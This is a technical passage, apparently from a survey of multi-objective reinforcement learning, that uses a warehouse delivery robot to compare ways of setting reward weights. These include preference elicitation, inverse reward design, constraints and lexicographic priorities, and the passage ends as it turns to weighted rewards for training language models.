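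Even a trial that finds the true optimum only narrows the weights to a region. Suppose two teams tune identical robots by trial and error. One stops at c = 30 and the other at c = 65, and both robots take the slow way, with 0.15 collisions a shift. A year later the company fits better sensors, which cut the chance of a collision on the fast way from 0.02 to 0.015 but don't change it on the slow way. Both teams retrain with their old weights. The fast way now scores 60 − 0.9c, which beats the slow way whenever c is below 40. The second team's robot keeps taking the slow way, but the first team's robot switches to the fast way and averages 0.9 collisions a shift, six times as many as before.

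## Inferring weights from human judgements

If a colleague asks the designer of the delivery robot whether she would accept 30 fewer parcels a shift in exchange for 1.05 fewer collisions, her answer shows whether c is above or below 28.6, and she doesn't have to state a value for c. Several methods infer weights from answers like this.

The idea works for any number of weights. A trajectory is the record of one run, and it has a total for each reward basis function. Call the list of totals x. If somebody prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, and her preferences follow a weighted sum with weights w, then

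w · (x(A) − x(B)) ≥ 0.

The totals are known, so this is a linear inequality in the unknown weights. It rules out every set of weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each new answer can rule out more, and those that remain always form a convex set. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change which inequalities they satisfy, so the answers can determine only the ratios between weights.

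Suppose the designer prefers a shift with 30 parcels and no collisions to one with 50 parcels and one collision. If c is the penalty for a collision, measured in parcels, then 30 ≥ 50 − c, so c is at least 20. If she also prefers 60 parcels with one collision to 20 parcels with none, c is at most 40. Asking her whether a collision outweighs 10 parcels would add no information, because her first answer already implies that it does.

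### Choosing the next question

Shi and Knox choose each question to rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as they can. They find a central point in the set of weights that are still possible, then ask for a comparison whose boundary passes through that point. They generate the trajectories to be compared instead of taking them from recordings.

With two weights, the procedure is simple enough to follow by hand. Let p be the weight on a parcel and q the weight on a collision, both between 0 and 1, so that c = q/p. At the start, the possible weights fill a square with its centre at (½, ½). The boundary through that point is c = 1, so the method asks whether the designer would accept one more collision to deliver one more parcel. She refuses, which leaves the triangle where q is larger than p. The centre of the triangle is at p = ⅓ and q = ⅔, so the next offer is two parcels. (This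 version drops inequalities that later answers make redundant, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Suppose a collision is really worth 35 parcels to her.

| Question | Parcels offered for one more collision | Answer | Values of c still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Refuses each | Above 16 |
| 6 | 32 | Refuses | Above 32 |
| 7 | 64 | Accepts | 32 to 64 |
| 8 | 42.7 | Accepts | 32 to 42.7 |
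| 9 | 36.6 | Accepts | 32 to 36.6 |

Each answer halves the remaining area. After seven answers, every value of c still possible lies between 28.6 and 66.7, so the slow way is optimal for all of them.

None of these questions requires a training run. In general, their number grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of weights, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error allowed in the weights. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, eight weights need about five times as many questions as two. Extra precision has a smaller effect. With two weights, making ε ten times smaller adds only about 43% more questions.

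Either answer to a question always leaves some weights possible, so the answers never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also hides mistakes. If the designer mistakenly accepts 16 parcels on question 5, all later offers will be below 16. She will refuse them, and the estimate will rise towards 16. The robot will then take the fast way, and her answers will not reveal the mistake. Repeating a few earlier questions would catch some mistakes.

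Made-up trajectories may also describe shifts that the robot could never have, such as one with 90 parcels. This is harmless if her preferences follow a weighted sum, because c is then the same for every shift. But she first chose c = 25 by picturing one collision next to a pile of parcels, and to answer these questions she must picture much the same thing nine times. Shi and Knox suggest making the made-up trajectories more realistic if people find them hard to judge.

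### Comparing whole policies

Real trajectories can mislead too. About 30% of shifts on the fast way have no collisions, by luck, and somebody who watched one would think the fast way was perfect. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses people's comparisons of whole policies.

A policy is a long list of states and actions that nobody can judge by reading, so they summarise it with a few trajectories and a percentage for each. They prove that with k objectives, k + 1 trajectories are always enough to reproduce the policy's return vector exactly. For example, the fast policy becomes "60 parcels, with one collision on 80% of shifts and two on 20%", and the slow policy becomes "30 parcels, with no collisions on 85% of shifts and one on 15%". A random sample of shifts would be easier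 to produce, but it might contain no collisions, even though a user may care about nothing else.

The policy must be able to produce every trajectory in its summary, which rules out impossible journeys, such as one that jumps from Manhattan to New Orleans between two steps. But a policy can have more than one accurate summary. "No collisions on 40% of shifts and two on 60%" also averages 1.2 collisions per shift, and a person might react to it differently.

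To learn how much better one policy is than another, Shao and colleagues mix policies with doing nothing. The designer could compare taking the detour on every shift with taking the slow way on some shifts and standing still on the others. If she finds them equally good when the robot takes the slow way on five shifts out of six, then ⅚ × (30 − 0.15c) = 20, which gives c = 40. People can't judge such fractions exactly, though. If the two options seem about equally good to her at every fraction from 80% to 87%, c could be anywhere from 33 to 47.

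The method needs a number of questions proportional to k log(k/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in value that the user notices. For a fixed number of objectives, the guaranteed bound on how far the final policy falls short of the user's optimum shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so a user who notices differences 1,000 times smaller gets a bound only ten times tighter. Shao and colleagues don't know whether a better guarantee is possible.

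They also assume that the environment is fully known, and their algorithm may have to solve it on the order of k² times to find policies worth comparing. The designer therefore gets realistic questions only after much of the computation she might have hoped to avoid by specifying weights in advance.

### Checking weights against a ranking

People's judgements can also test weights that somebody has already written, before any agent trains on them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories or policies, and the reward function ranks the same ones by their return. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

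(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Rescaling the reward doesn't change it. Neither does adding potential-based shaping, provided the trajectories in each pair start in the same way.

Suppose the designer ranks the slow way first, the detour second and the fast way last.

| c | Ranking by weighted return | Coefficient |
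|---|---|---|
| 25 | Fast, slow, detour | −0.33 |
| 30 | Slow, fast, detour | 0.33 |
| 35 | Slow, detour, fast | 1 |

The robot already takes the slow way at c = 30, but the coefficient is still low because it also depends on the order of the policies that the robot does not choose. The coefficient reaches 1 only when c is between 33.3 and 66.7.

A reward function can have a fairly high coefficient and still disagree with people about an important choice. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving with a 10% risk of a crash therefore has an average return of 4, which is better than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function ranks the other five of the six pairs as people do, so the coefficient is 0.67. But if no safe drive is available, the car has to choose between the risky drive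 and staying parked, and the reward function favours driving.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the hunger and thirst grid world after being shown how an expert had ranked 12 trajectories. Without the coefficient, the practitioners chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With it, they were right 93% of the time, and a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%. They also found the task much less demanding than without the coefficient. One participant said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" what would happen.

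The expert's ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human errors. The study shows that practitioners can use a correct ranking effectively. If a real expert misjudged some trajectories, those errors would also distort the coefficient.

### Fitting weights to imperfect answers

A collection of human answers may well contain contradictions. If one answer requires c to be at least 32 and another requires it to be at most 16, no weights satisfy both. Most methods therefore treat answers as partly random. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

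1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is the return. At c = 35, a shift with 30 parcels and no collisions scores 30, and one with 60 parcels and one collision scores 25. The model predicts that the designer will choose the first 99% of the time. If all the weights were ten times smaller, the difference would be 0.5 and the prediction 62%. The overall size of the weights makes no difference to the optimal policy, but in this model it expresses how reliably she answers.

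The standard method picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. An answer that contradicts the others can strongly influence the result, because the method heavily penalises weights that make any answer very improbable. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* proposes an alternative called Soft-TAC, which fits the weights using a smooth version of the coefficient. Under Soft-TAC, an answer loses its influence once the fitted reward strongly contradicts it.

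The researchers compared the two methods in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They labelled the faster lap in 1,429 pairs and used each method to set the weight on progress along the track, which is 1 in the default reward. The standard method gave a weight of 0.5 because a minority of pairs that it couldn't fit cancelled out the rest. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7. Agents trained with that weight had an average best lap of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for the standard method's weight and 276.0 for the default.

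Another test shows that even weights inferred from human preferences can be a poor guide to behaviour. Given 118 comparisons that favoured aggressive driving, Soft-TAC raised the weight on overtaking from 0.5 to 2.7 and cut the collision penalty almost to zero. The agents left the track and hit other cars more often than with the default reward, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes or finish in better positions.

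Soft-TAC also fitted all eight weights of the moon lander that practitioners had tuned by hand. With 148 preferences from one person, its agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard method, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Agents trained on the game's own reward landed there 100% of the time, so the preferences did not lead to the best weights available.

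### Treating written weights as evidence

The weights a designer has written are evidence of her preferences. Inverse reward design, a method introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, estimates what she wanted based on how those weights worked in the environment where she tested them.

They assume that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, judged by her true preferences. If her true weights are w* and the written weights w produce the policy π_w, then

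probability of writing w ∝ exp(β w* · V(π_w)),

where V(π_w) is the return vector in the test environment and β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible w*.

Suppose the robot's designer could have written c = 10, 50 or 80, which lead the robot to take the fast way, the slow way and the detour, respectively. She wrote 50. Let β = 1, and suppose four possible true values of c seemed equally likely beforehand.

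| True c | True value of fast, slow, detour | Chance that she writes 50 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36, 27, 20 | 0.01% | Below 0.1% |
| 40 | 12, 24, 20 | 98% | 53.6% |
| 60 | −12, 21, 20 | 73% | 39.9% |
| 80 | −36, 18, 20 | 12% | 6.5% |

The last column would be the same if the middle option had been 30 or 65, because the robot would still have taken the slow route. This helps the two teams that had stopped tuning at c = 30 and c = 65. Their robots treated those numbers as exact and behaved differently once they had better sensors.

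Under inverse reward design, both robots would consider 40, 60 and 80 as possible true values of c. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent choose the behaviour that does best under the worst of the plausible weights, measured relative to a reference point. In their tests, the behaviour from the training environment worked best as that reference. Compared with the old slow way, the fast way with new sensors is 30 points worse if c = 80, and the detour is 4 points worse if c = 40. The slow way is the reference here, so its difference is zero for every value of c, and both robots stick to it.

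In their lava experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. A reward that heavily penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on the training maps as the written reward, so the agent had no evidence about the lava weight and avoided lava in case it was bad. In harder versions, the agent had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell, but it still entered lava less often than an agent that took the reward literally. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

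Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their agent's caution would lead it to avoid even an unfamiliar pot of gold. Similarly, the warehouse robot would not use safer sensors to deliver more parcels, even if the designer would have wanted it to. The method also fails if no combination of the available features comes close to what the designer wants.

The written weights show only which behaviour the designer likes best in the test environment, not whether she would prefer the fast way or the detour if the slow way were closed. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gets this information by asking the designer to choose between reward functions that lead to suboptimal behaviour. In the paper's example, Alice's software correctly buys a $7 non-stop flight, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. The method offers her two reward functions, one that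 would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which reveals her preference for avoiding overnight flights.

The robot's designer could choose between c = 10 and c = 80, which amounts to choosing between the fast way and the detour. Her answer would show whether c is above or below 33.3. In simulations, a series of as few as five small choices led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. The simulated designers made the kind of random errors that the method assumes, but real people may not.

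### Learning the objectives too

Earlier methods need someone to write the basis functions first, but newer ones try to learn several objectives from comparisons. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) show a "teacher" two short clips and a set of weights, and ask which clip is better under those weights. Their teacher is a script that has access to the true rewards. A human teacher would have to work out what "70% safety and 30% speed" means for each pair of clips, and people find that kind of judgement hard.

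*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward for each of several teachers who want different things. For instance, one teacher wants a simulated animal to run fast, while another wants it to move slowly and save energy. The algorithm trains six policies with different weights on the teachers' rewards. It adjusts these weights to spread the policies across the possible trade-offs, and does not infer how much each teacher should count.

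In four simulated tasks with scripted teachers, LEMUR came closest to agents trained on the true rewards. Its clearest advantage over Mu and colleagues' method was on a hopping robot, where its hypervolume (a measure of how much of the range of possible outcomes a set of policies covers) was 3.67 million compared with 2.27 million. The differences on the other three tasks were within one standard deviation.

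Agents that combined the teachers' preferences into one reward made little progress. But the researchers scored LEMUR on whichever of its policies suited each teacher best, which favours a set of policies over a single compromise.

LEMUR normally used 3,900 answers per teacher, though 260 were enough for adequate policies, and it performed reasonably well when 15% of the answers were wrong. Adikari and colleagues also acted as teachers, each giving 200 answers in under half an hour. The resulting behaviour looked like a compromise between a fast, bounding run and a low crouch, but they present this only as a demonstration that the method can work with people. At the warehouse, LEMUR could learn what the manager and the safety officer each want, but the two would still have to agree on a policy.

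People sometimes can't choose between two options because each is better in one way and worse in another. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer "incomparable" as well as "better", "worse" or "equal". In their model, this answer becomes more likely as the gains on some objectives and the losses on others grow. The designer might well give it when c is close to 28.6 and the fast and slow ways nearly balance, which is also where a clear answer would be most useful for choosing a policy.

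Drago and colleagues prove limits on what we can learn from such answers. With two objectives, enough varied answers determine their sum. They also determine the separate objectives, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives can produce the same answers. Fitting the model is also harder, because an ordinary algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution. A designer who can write separate terms for parcels and collisions should therefore probably do so, and use comparisons only for the weights.

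### When small errors matter

Even a small error in the weights can leave it unclear how the robot should behave. Suppose the true value of c is 35 and the method of Shi and Knox has found the parcel weight p to within 0.01, with q = 1. Then c could be anywhere from 26 to 54. The fast way is optimal at the lower end of that range and the slow way at the upper end.

If the true value of c is 30 and the estimate is 28, the robot takes the fast way, which scores 24, instead of the slow way, which scores 25.5. The loss is minor if the weighted sum describes her preferences. If she is horrified anyway, a more precise estimate of c would not help, because her answers about imaginary shifts did not reflect how she feels about real ones.

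Once she knows the return vectors, she only has to say whether she prefers the slow way to the fast way, and whether she prefers the detour to the slow way. Both comparisons are between outcomes she would actually get.

Inferring c has the advantage that the estimate can still be useful when the warehouse changes. If her answers have placed c between 32 and 64 and somebody opens the gate, the detour is the best route for every value in that range, so she doesn't need to answer any more questions. If the company fits better sensors instead, the fast way is best when c is below 40 and the slow way is best when it is above 40, so she has to answer at least one more question.

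## Preferences that no fixed weights can express

Every method so far for finding weights has assumed that suitable weights exist. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give a small example in which they don't. A robot taxi is in neighbourhood A and has three time steps left before it must recharge. At each step it can give a ride within its current neighbourhood or drive empty to the other one. It can stay in A and give three rides, drive to B at once and give two rides there, or give one ride in A, drive to B and give one there. The ride totals for (A, B) are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

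Suppose the operator wants both neighbourhoods to get some service and therefore prefers (1, 1). If a ride in A has weight a and a ride in B has weight b, the three plans score 3a, 2b and a + b. The balanced plan beats the first only if b is more than 2a, and beats the second only if a is more than b. No positive weights meet both conditions. As the operator raises b, the taxi switches from serving only A to serving only B when b passes 1.5a, and it never serves both.

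A non-linear utility function can express the preference. Peng and colleagues use Nash social welfare, which for two objectives is the square root of the product of their values. The balanced plan scores 1 and the other two score 0.

### Averages and single runs

The operator could also toss a coin before each run, and have the taxi stay in A on heads and go to B on tails. This averages 1.5 rides in A and 1 in B, which Pareto-dominates (1, 1). But on every single run, one neighbourhood gets no taxi at all. Which plan is better depends on when the operator applies the utility function:

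- **Utility of expected totals:** average the totals over many runs, then apply the function. The coin toss scores √(1.5 × 1) ≈ 1.22 and the balanced plan scores 1.
- **Expected utility of totals:** apply the function to each run, then average. The coin toss scores 0, because every run scores 0, and the balanced plan still scores 1.

Researchers call these criteria "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns". They always agree when the objectives are combined in a weighted sum. Rodriguez-Soto recommends the first for someone who drives to work every day and cares about the average journey, and the second for a patient who will have a treatment only once.

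The delivery robot's designer might also want no shift to have more than one collision. On the fast way, about a third of shifts have two or more. The robot could instead take the fast way until its first collision and the detour for the rest of the shift. It would average about 43 parcels and 0.7 collisions, and never have two collisions in one shift.

No value of c leads to this policy, because a mixture of fast and slow shifts with the same average number of collisions delivers more parcels, about 46, and so has a higher weighted return. Under a weighted sum, a collision that has already happened subtracts the same amount from every remaining option, so it gives the robot no reason to change its behaviour.

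An agent with a non-linear utility function may therefore need to remember how much of each reward it has already collected. Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose utility is the product of its two reward totals, and which can still collect either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If the agent considers only future rewards, (1, 1) is better, since its product is 1 and the other's is 0. But if it has already collected (0, 10), adding (1, 1) brings its totals to (1, 11), with a product of 11, while adding (10, 0) brings them to (10, 10), with a product of 100.

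Ordinary value iteration considers only future rewards, so it would choose wrongly here. Peng and colleagues use a version that also tracks the totals so far and the number of steps left. It rounds the totals to a grid, because otherwise it might have to consider every possible history. They prove that the result is close to optimal if small changes in the totals make only small changes in utility. For a fixed number of objectives, the running time then does not grow exponentially with the number of states.

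### When weights are enough

If only average returns matter and the agent may randomise, weights are less limited than the taxi example suggests. When the attainable return vectors form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, every Pareto-optimal vector is optimal for some weights. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that the vectors always form a polytope in a finite problem with discounted rewards, and that the weights can all be positive.

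The proof finds the weights. Take a Pareto-optimal vector V and, among the attainable vectors that are at least as good as V on every objective, look for the one with the largest sum. Only V itself qualifies, since any other would dominate it. This search is a linear programme with a lower limit for each objective. Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, which is zero or positive and measures how much the limit holds back the best sum. By the duality theorem of linear programming, V also maximises

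(1 + λ₁)V₁ + (1 + λ₂)V₂ + …

over all attainable vectors, with no limits at all. So the weights are the multipliers plus one.

The taxi's balanced plan is not a counterexample, because the coin toss dominates it on average. The food stash that no weights select in the guinea pig's maze is not one either, because a mixture of two other stashes provides more of both foods.

But if V is a mixture, the policies it combines score just as well as V, so a designer can't reliably get that mixture by setting weights.

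### A limit on collisions

She can ask for it with a constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a constrained Markov decision process as one with several reward functions, where one sets the objective and the others restrict the policies. In its author's view, more often than not, the problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with multiple objectives.

Suppose the robot's designer wants as many parcels as possible with an average of at most 0.1 collisions a shift. The slow way averages 30 parcels and 0.15 collisions a shift, and the detour averages 20 parcels and no collisions. The best solution is to work the slow way on two shifts out of three and take the detour on the third. That averages exactly 0.1 collisions and (30 + 30 + 20)/3 ≈ 26.7 parcels a shift.

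To check that no policy does better, we can score each policy by the number of parcels it delivers minus 66.7 for each collision. The slow way and the detour both score 20, and no policy scores more. So a policy with C collisions can deliver at most 20 + 66.7C parcels, which is 26.7 when C is 0.1.

A collision penalty of 66.7 is the Lagrange multiplier on the collision limit. At this weight the mixture of the slow way and the detour is optimal, but so is either policy alone. The robot switches from the slow way to the detour at this weight, so an algorithm that raises the penalty when there are more collisions than the limit allows, and lowers it when there are fewer, would tend to hover around 66.7 and switch between the two policies. The designer would then have to keep both policies and alternate them, because neither alone is the solution to the constrained problem.

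She didn't choose the number 66.7, and she could not have worked it out from her limit. It comes from the return vectors of the slow way and the detour, so somebody has to solve the problem to find it. It also changes with the warehouse:

| Warehouse | Best policy with at most 0.1 collisions | Parcels | Implied price of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Slow way on 2 shifts in 3, detour on the third | 26.7 | 66.7 |
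| Gate open | Fast way on 1 shift in 12, detour on the rest | 32.5 | 25 |
| Detour blocked | Slow way on 2 shifts in 3, standing still on the third | 20 | 200 |

A fixed weight keeps the exchange rate between parcels and collisions the same in every warehouse but lets the number of collisions vary, and a limit on collisions does the reverse. The limit is easier to explain to a safety officer, and with one the designer would not have been surprised by 1.2 collisions a shift. But she no longer controls how many parcels she gives up for safety. Suppose she would give up 35 parcels to prevent one collision. In the original warehouse, tightening the limit from 0.15 to 0.1 collisions a shift loses 3.3 parcels a shift to prevent 0.05 collisions. That is 66 parcels per collision, nearly twice the rate she thinks reasonable. She would have preferred to use the slow way every day.

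The limit also doesn't specify what she is averaging over. People who work on the slow shifts face an average of 0.15 collisions per shift, while those on the detour shifts face none. The robot could spread the risk evenly by making 20 slow trips and 6 detours on every shift, with two steps unused. Each shift would then have 0.1 collisions on average and deliver 26 parcels.

### Strict priority and thresholds

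A lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives and compares options on each one only when they tie on all the objectives above it, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The robot takes the detour if the designer ranks collisions first and the fast way if she ranks parcels first, so neither ordering selects the slow way.

Putting collisions first amounts to giving them an infinite penalty. Even if a route allowed 59 parcels a shift with one collision every thousand years, the robot would still take the detour and deliver 20, and if the detour were blocked, it would stand still.

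In any one warehouse, a large enough weight c has the same result as strict priority. Any c above 66.7 is enough when the detour is open, but when it is blocked, c has to exceed 200 before the robot stands still. A designer who always wants avoiding collisions to come first would have to know every warehouse the robot might work in to choose a safe c, but she can specify the ordering without knowing any of them.

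*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines two other rules that don't use weights. One ranks policies by their worst result on any objective, which makes sense only if the objectives share a scale. The other sets a threshold for each objective and ranks policies by how many they meet. If the designer asks for at least 30 parcels and at most 0.15 collisions, only the slow way meets both thresholds. If she instead asks for at least 32 parcels and at most 0.2 collisions, no policy meets both, so the fast way, the detour and standing still each meet one and tie for first. She could not have known that 32 parcels was too many for that collision limit without knowing what the robot can do.

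### Is one reward enough?

These alternatives are central to a dispute about whether a single reward can represent everything an agent should aim for. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their reward is a single number at each step, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They prefer this to separate methods for multi-objective or risk-sensitive problems because a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Sutton, a co-author, had told critics after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

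In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and colleagues accept that one reward can represent a weighted sum of objectives, but point out that some policies are not optimal for any weights, and one of those may be the best compromise. Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find, because returns respond to weights in a highly non-linear way. In the team's own work on avoiding side effects, tuning a single-reward agent to behave safely was sometimes much slower than tuning a multi-objective agent. They also argue that the multi-objective approach is the more general one, since a problem with one objective is a special case of a problem with any number.

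Vamplew and colleagues also object, as Hayes and colleagues do, that an agent trained on one combined reward must relearn when people's preferences change. Vamplew and colleagues concede that multi-objective methods generally need more computation, especially with many objectives, and that researchers have spent far less time refining these methods.

A defender of the single reward could reply that it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. For example, the taxi could receive a reward of 1 on the step that completes service to both neighbourhoods, and 0 on every other step. The balanced plan is then optimal, as long as the state records where the taxi has already given rides. The same approach works for any utility function of a run's totals if the designer adds the totals so far to the state and gives the utility as a reward at the end.

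Vamplew and colleagues anticipate this. If the utility depends on reaching a threshold, the total may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so nobody can calculate the reward until the run ends. Software outside the agent has to keep the totals, and the agent receives a reward of zero at every step except the last. It would have much less to learn from than a robot that earns a reward for each parcel.

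The reply also fails when the utility function applies to averages over many runs. Under any single reward, including a weighted sum, a mixture of two policies never scores higher than the better of the two. But with a limit of 0.1 collisions on average, alternating between the slow way and the detour is better than using either alone, because the slow way exceeds the limit and the detour delivers fewer parcels. No single reward can express that preference, no matter how much history the state includes.

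### What the theorems say

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, specifies exactly what goals must be like for a single reward to be enough. Skalse and Abate answer a narrower question about rankings of all policies based on their return vectors. They prove that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Lexicographic orderings, worst-case rules, threshold counts and constraints all fail this condition, apart from trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

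The robot's limit of 0.1 collisions shows why. Standing still meets the limit and the slow way doesn't, so standing still ranks higher. For a weighted sum to agree, 0 must exceed 30 − 0.15c, so c must be above 200. But alternating between the slow way and the detour also ranks above taking the detour every day, and this requires c to be below 66.7. No value of c does both. (A designer might well reply that she doesn't think a useless robot is better than one with 0.15 collisions a shift. In that case her objection is to the limit itself.)

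The reward here must rank every pair of policies correctly. A weaker requirement is that it make one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that some reward always can, provided the policy always takes the same action in a given state. They consider this version of the question trivial and prefer the stricter one because training often stops short of the optimum, so the ranking of suboptimal policies affects which one the designer ends up with. The weaker version is also little help to someone writing a reward in advance, since she would already have to know which policy she wanted.

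Without fixed weights, there may be no best policy. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) sets out to characterise the utility functions that guarantee that one exists and the preferences that a utility function can express. It covers only the utility of expected totals, and Rodriguez-Soto extended the work to both criteria in 2026.

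In one of the later examples, an agent makes a single choice between results of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its user cares more about the second objective but doesn't want the agent to neglect the first entirely. The utility is half the average result on the first objective plus the average result on the second, with a bonus of 1 if the first average is above zero. If the agent picks (1, 0) with probability p, the utility is 2 − p/2 for any positive p, so a smaller positive p is always better. But at p = 0 the agent loses the bonus and the utility drops to 1, so no choice of p is optimal.

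The robot's designer could create the same problem by asking for "fewer than 0.1" collisions instead of "at most 0.1". An average of 0.099 would be allowed, but so would 0.0999, which would make more parcels possible, and there would always be another allowed average even closer to 0.1. Rodriguez-Soto proves that if a utility function is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, and applies to average totals, there is a best policy for any given starting state. If the function applies to the totals of each run instead, his proof relies on an assumption that he expects to hold but hasn't proved.

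A policy that is best from the start may also look wrong later. In another example, the utility is the sum of the squares of two totals. The agent first collects (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). From the start, (4, 4) is the better choice because it brings the final utility to 41 instead of 37. But counting only the rewards collected from the second state onward, (0, 6) is better, with a utility of 36 instead of 32. Rodriguez-Soto calls such policies contradictory and wants algorithms that detect them. In this case, the contradiction disappears if the agent keeps track of the (1, 0) it has already collected, as it would under Peng and colleagues' method.

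He also examines which preferences have a utility function. No utility function ranks every possible result correctly under a lexicographic ordering. Suppose the first objective has priority and the available results are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and any mixture of them. Weights of 10 and 1 correctly rank (1, 1) as the best. But they give (1, 0) a score of 10 and the mixture (0.999, 1) a score of 10.99, although (1, 0) should rank higher. A larger first weight would rank this pair correctly but would still misrank some pairs whose values on the first objective are closer together.

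To choose a policy, we only need a utility function that has the same best policies as the preference. Rodriguez-Soto proves that such a function exists whenever the preference can compare any two results, is consistent, and has a best policy in every state. His proof builds the function by giving positive scores to the best results and zero to everything else, so anyone using this construction would have to find the best results first.

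### Limits and orderings as settings

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* compares strict priority with weighted sums in practice. Its robots were already trained and did not learn from a weighted reward, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about reward design. In the main test, a simulated delivery robot had to avoid steps too high for it to climb and, as a lower priority, keep off lawns.

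At each adjustment, the lexicographic method starts with the change that would best reduce driving on grass. It then adds the smallest correction needed to make the risk from steps fall at a required rate. The size of this correction is again a multiplier, a weight the software recalculates every time. Finally, the software chooses among 16 candidate routes. It keeps those whose risk is close to the lowest, narrows them to those that cross the least lawn, and then to those that make the most progress.

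The researchers ran 60 deliveries three times with each method, and used the three best weighted sums from a search over 12 settings.

| Method | Deliveries completed, of 60 | Metres on lawn | Failures at high steps | Metres driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44.3 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums | 49.7 to 51.0 | 6.3 to 6.8 | 5.7 to 8.3 | 27.4 to 27.7 |
| Lexicographic | 56.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

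The researchers explain that a long route can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps the priorities in order on one delivery may not do so on the next. Setting c = 100, for example, gives the same result as strict priority only until somebody blocks the detour. The lexicographic method made the robot drive more than nine metres further per delivery, which can't be seen from the ordering alone.

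Where the costs stayed on a similar scale, weights did just as well. A robot arm that had to carry objects without passing too near other things succeeded 81% of the time with the lexicographic method and 78% with a tuned weighted sum, a difference within the variation between repeats. However, the lexicographic method needed less tuning. In a test with fixed obstacles, the researchers varied each method's main setting from 0.001 to 1,000. The lexicographic method succeeded every time at any setting from 0.1 upwards. The weighted sum did so only at a weight of 1, and its success rate was 90% at weights of 10 and above and 45% at 0.01.

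The lexicographic setting controls how fast the risk must fall, and requiring a faster fall than necessary changes little. A weight keeps pushing the arm away from obstacles even when it is already safe, so too large a weight drives it off its intended route. But when the researchers made each adjustment four times larger, the lexicographic method's success rate fell from 100% to 75%, about the same as the 73% for the best fixed weight at that adjustment size.

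This approach also requires choosing numbers. The delivery robot treated two routes as equally safe if their risk scores were within 0.1 of each other, as equally good for the lawns within 0.05, and as equally fast within 1.5 metres. Without such tolerances, tiny differences in a noisy risk estimate would usually determine the route, and the lawns would hardly ever matter. Each tolerance is a threshold that somebody has to set, for example by deciding how much extra risk is negligible.

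The deliveries suited strict priority because the robot never had to give one up to obey both priorities. The researchers chose pairs of doors for which the direct route usually crossed a lawn, but they made sure there was always an all-pavement route at most 61% longer than the shortest possible route.

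## Weighting several rewards when training language models

A developer training a language model also often has several aims. She may want its answers to be correct, short and clear, or helpful and harmless. The usual method is a weighted sum of rewards. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token. The reward usually arrives when the response is complete.

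Some rewards are simple rules. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a maths model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Qualities such as helpfulness need a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. The weight on a reward model's score also multiplies any error in that score.

Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training doesn't over-optimise an imperfect reward. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, write the goal for each reward as

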